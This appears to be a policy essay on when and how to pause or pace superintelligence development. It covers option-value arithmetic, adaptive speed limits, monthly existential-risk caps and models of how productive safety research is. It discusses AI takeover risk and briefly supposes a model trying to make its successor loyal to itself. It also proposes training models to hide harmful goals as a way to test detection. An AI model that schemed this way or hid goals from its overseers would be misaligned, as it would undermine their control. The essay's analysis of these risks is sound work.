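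Suppose people have 40 years left on average and a successful launch of superintelligence would add 20. There is an 80 percent chance that the launch has a negligible risk of killing everyone and a 20 percent chance that the risk is 50 percent, so the average risk is 10 percent. Launching now gives people an average of 0.9 × 60, or 54 years, which is much better than the 40 they would have if they never launched.

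Now suppose that a year of research would reveal whether the risk is high or negligible. If it is negligible, people launch and have 60 years. If it is high, launching would give them only 30 years on average, so they refuse and keep their 40 years. Waiting gives an average of 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40, or 56 years, two more than launching now. Slightly under 1 percent of people would die during the year and miss the extra 20 years, which lowers the average by less than 0.2 years. People should therefore wait, even though launching now is better than never launching.

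More generally, let h be the probability that the risk is high and p the size of that high risk. A disaster costs L, a success adds G, and the wait itself costs c. Waiting pays when

h × (p × L − (1 − p) × G) > c.

In the example, the left side is 0.2 × (20 − 10), or 2 years. If the high risk were only 30 percent, the part in parentheses would be negative. People would then launch whatever the research revealed, so they would have no reason to wait for it.

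The research also has to produce an answer before the launch. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of succeeding within the year, the gain would shrink to 0.2 years, about as much as waiting would lose. Irving expects the most important questions about AI to remain unanswered until it is too late. If he is right, a short pause won't reveal much, although researchers might still use it to make the system safer. The answer has to be reliable too. A test that half of the dangerous systems could pass would be worth only half as much. This is a problem for Bostrom's policy of launching early after repeated passes.

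Option value doesn't always favor stopping now. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid overregulation in the short term while building their ability to regulate competently later. This approach keeps more choices open if officials can recognize the danger before the irreversible step and act in time. If capabilities jump suddenly, a government that planned to intervene in the last year before that step might not realize the year had come until it was too late.

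### Speed limits that change with the evidence

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied similar reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes firms more productive but may turn out to be harmful, and some firms that have adopted it can't switch back. Society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because more is at stake before anyone knows how dangerous it is. The model suits serious misuse better than extinction, since it assumes the economy survives.

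People can also learn about a technology by using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. Scaling up a technology reveals more about its effects but can't be reversed, while waiting is safer but delays the benefits. The firm that chooses the pace may know more than the regulator, and it may care less than society does about the harm or gain more from success.

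They prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm can scale up the technology in each period and changes as the regulator learns more. For example, an agency might let developers double the computing power used for their largest models each year, allow a larger increase after reassuring results, and allow none after a serious incident.

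The regulator doesn't need to tax the firm as well. In the model, the firm is always at least as willing to take risks as society is, so society would share any reason the firm has for going slower than the limit. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists which assumed that firms learn only by doing, recommended a fixed tax up to a hard quota. The adaptive limit also has a political advantage, because among rules with the same guarantee, it is the only one that a later government would never have reason to replace.

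The theorem covers one firm with no rivals, so a foreign competitor could still take the step the limit forbids. The regulator also has to work out the best path from what it knows, which is what people disagree about. A slow approach to a fatal level of capability helps only if some warning appears on the way.

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a speed limit under which a company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland estimates that this would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version, which would cause a delay of about four weeks if the company kept it up. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next big training run delays dangerous capabilities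 by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The length of a pause can therefore be a poor guide to how much time it gains.

### A pause that never ends

Waiting keeps the choice open only if people can still launch superintelligence later. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a global pause that would hopefully last for decades, and says people might use the time to "fortify" it so that it could last indefinitely. Such a pause could permanently prevent superintelligence.

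*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous essay on LessWrong, argues that even a temporary pause could have much the same effect. It claims that only two basic forces push AI forward, rising investment and Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips). Investment depends on momentum, borrowing costs and the mood of the markets, so it would be hard to restart once it stopped. A pause therefore "probably equals an AI winter", with only Moore's law left to drive progress. The essay concludes that now may be the best chance anyone will ever have to build superintelligence, and that never building it would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

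Even if wolajacy is right about investment, progress would slow rather than stop. The computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to an estimate Gan cites. Suppose superintelligence needs 64 times as much computing power as today's models. At the recent rate, developers would have that much in three years. If growth came only from Moore's law, with computing power doubling every two years, they would have it in twelve. Many people would die during the extra nine years, but a delay of that length is very different from never building superintelligence.

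Some technologies have recovered after losing support, and others have not. Funding for AI research collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and it recovered both times. But nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, and no supersonic airliner has carried passengers since Concorde retired in 2003. Those projects cost more than people were willing to pay. AI companies already have paying customers, so investors would have more reason to return.

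A pause on training also wouldn't have to cut off the companies' income. Under the simplest of the AI Futures Project's proposals, companies would stop improving their models and use all their computing power to serve customers. They would keep their data centers and could resume training later. This wouldn't fully reassure investors who had paid for the prospect of much better models. *Financial costs of an AI pause*, a LessWrong discussion of a two-year international pause, makes the point that money leaving one industry moves to the next-best one. That would reduce the harm to the economy, but AI companies might have to win the money back.

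Katja Grace thinks that people who worry that AI development would never restart after a pause trust the present generation too much compared with later ones. Later generations could end a pause, but nobody could reverse an extinction, although ending the pause would not help anyone who had died during it.

In the two-period example, waiting gained about 1.8 years net, while never restarting would lose roughly 16. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the pause becomes permanent is below about 11 percent. If the risk of launching were equally likely to be high or negligible, that limit would be nearly 50 percent. So wolajacy's worry could be enough to reject waiting for someone who thinks the launch is probably safe, but it is a much weaker objection for someone who thinks the launch is quite likely to be dangerous.

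How easily a pause can be reversed depends on its design. Under Irving's conditional pause, training restarts if others don't stop. The AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" so that unused chips couldn't cause a sudden jump if an international agreement collapsed. But destroying chips would also make superintelligence slower to build if people later decided it was safe.

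### A monthly limit on risk

Under the AI Futures Project's most ambitious proposal, independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk that each company's work will create over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require it to stay below a limit, such as a 1 percent existential risk per company per month.

The AI Futures Project gives a worked example, though it stresses that it is highly uncertain about the numbers. In the example, going at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could reduce the risk to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that works out at roughly 1 percent per company per month.

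A monthly limit on risk doesn't cap the total risk, however. If three companies each took a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every month, the total risk would reach 42 percent in 18 months and about 60 percent in 30. If they took the full 1 percent each month, going slower would make a catastrophe more likely. A government that cares about the total risk should also set a limit for the whole period.

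The AI Futures Project admits that its 1 percent limit is enormously high compared with the airliner standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Spread over a month, 1 percent is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times the airliner standard. The project argues that even 1 percent may be extremely difficult to achieve when AI is advancing so fast.

A limit on risk has some advantages over a simple slowdown. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. The company could keep using the model under a rule that only limits computing power, but a risk limit would give it a strong reason to withdraw the model until it had a remedy. Companies would also have a reason to choose safer methods, even much less efficient ones.

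But this approach depends on the assessors producing accurate numbers while companies press them for lower ones. A government could also use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. In August, the AI Futures Project called the approach its best guess at the ideal regime, but it has since argued in a post that the approach is not the right way to pace AI now. According to Lifland, the group sees more promise in limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

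### Combining the limit with a deadline

Gan uses a model to test whether a government could promise both a monthly risk limit and a deadline. The limit is about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The model covers the same 18 months as the AI Futures Project's example and allows up to 12 months of delay. It includes the danger of running a powerful AI and the danger of moving to a stronger one. Knowledge from safety research reduces both dangers for every later AI.

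With no safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the limit, so safety research would have to halve the risk nearly six times. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimates to infer how productive safety research is. If a company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them would take about 17 months, which fits within the 30 available. But if safety research were less than about 57 percent as productive as Gan infers, no plan could satisfy both promises.

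Gan's plan to spend a year on safety first requires safety research to be at least 69 percent as productive as Gan infers. At 69 percent, the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent and reduces services over five years by 13 percent. If the research is as productive as Gan infers, the chance of catastrophe falls to 2 percent.

The plan fails if safety research is much less productive. At half the inferred productivity, staying within the risk limit would take 25 months of delay, and at a quarter it would take 52 months. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could do harm, because the world would spend longer with dangerous models. In one such case, cutting capability research to about 8 percent of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points.

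The plan also depends on early lessons still applying to later models. If half of the knowledge became useless as models improved, safety research would have to be more productive than Gan infers. Gan gets the same productivity requirements whether the risk at full speed is 25, 10 or 5 percent, but only by tightening the monthly limit in proportion. If the government kept the original limit, a lower starting risk would make it easier to meet.

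Gan assumes that companies obey the rules and that the danger ends once AI can beat top experts, perhaps because AI that is still under control could help align its successors. If AI couldn't do this, the 8 percent figure would leave out much of the risk.

### Measuring what a delay would achieve

The most useful evidence would show how quickly safety research reduces danger. By a rough test based on Gan's numbers, the plan would work if companies that put all their computing power into safety could halve the risk of serious failure every four months. If each halving took much longer than five months, no plan could keep both promises. To gather this evidence, researchers could train models to hide harmful goals, ask a separate team to find them, and measure how much the failure rate falls as methods improve.

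They should also try last year's methods on this year's models. If the methods still work, a pause can start early. Otherwise, it may be better to wait until stronger models can help with the research, as Alexander hopes companies will do in his Plan C. If safety research becomes three times as productive but half of the early knowledge is lost, Gan finds that the best time to begin a year's pause is about nine months into the 18-month period. Waiting until then lowers the final risk only slightly, from about 30 to 27 percent.

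A short pause could test wolajacy's prediction about investment. If companies kept their customers and could still borrow to build data centers, a pause would look easier to reverse. If financing collapsed after a few months and didn't return when training resumed, fear of an AI winter would be much more credible.

Assessors could also predict what each new model will be able to do and how it will misbehave, then compare their predictions with what they find. A record of safe releases would be more reassuring if the predictions became more accurate over time, but it would be little guide to the next model if large surprises continued.
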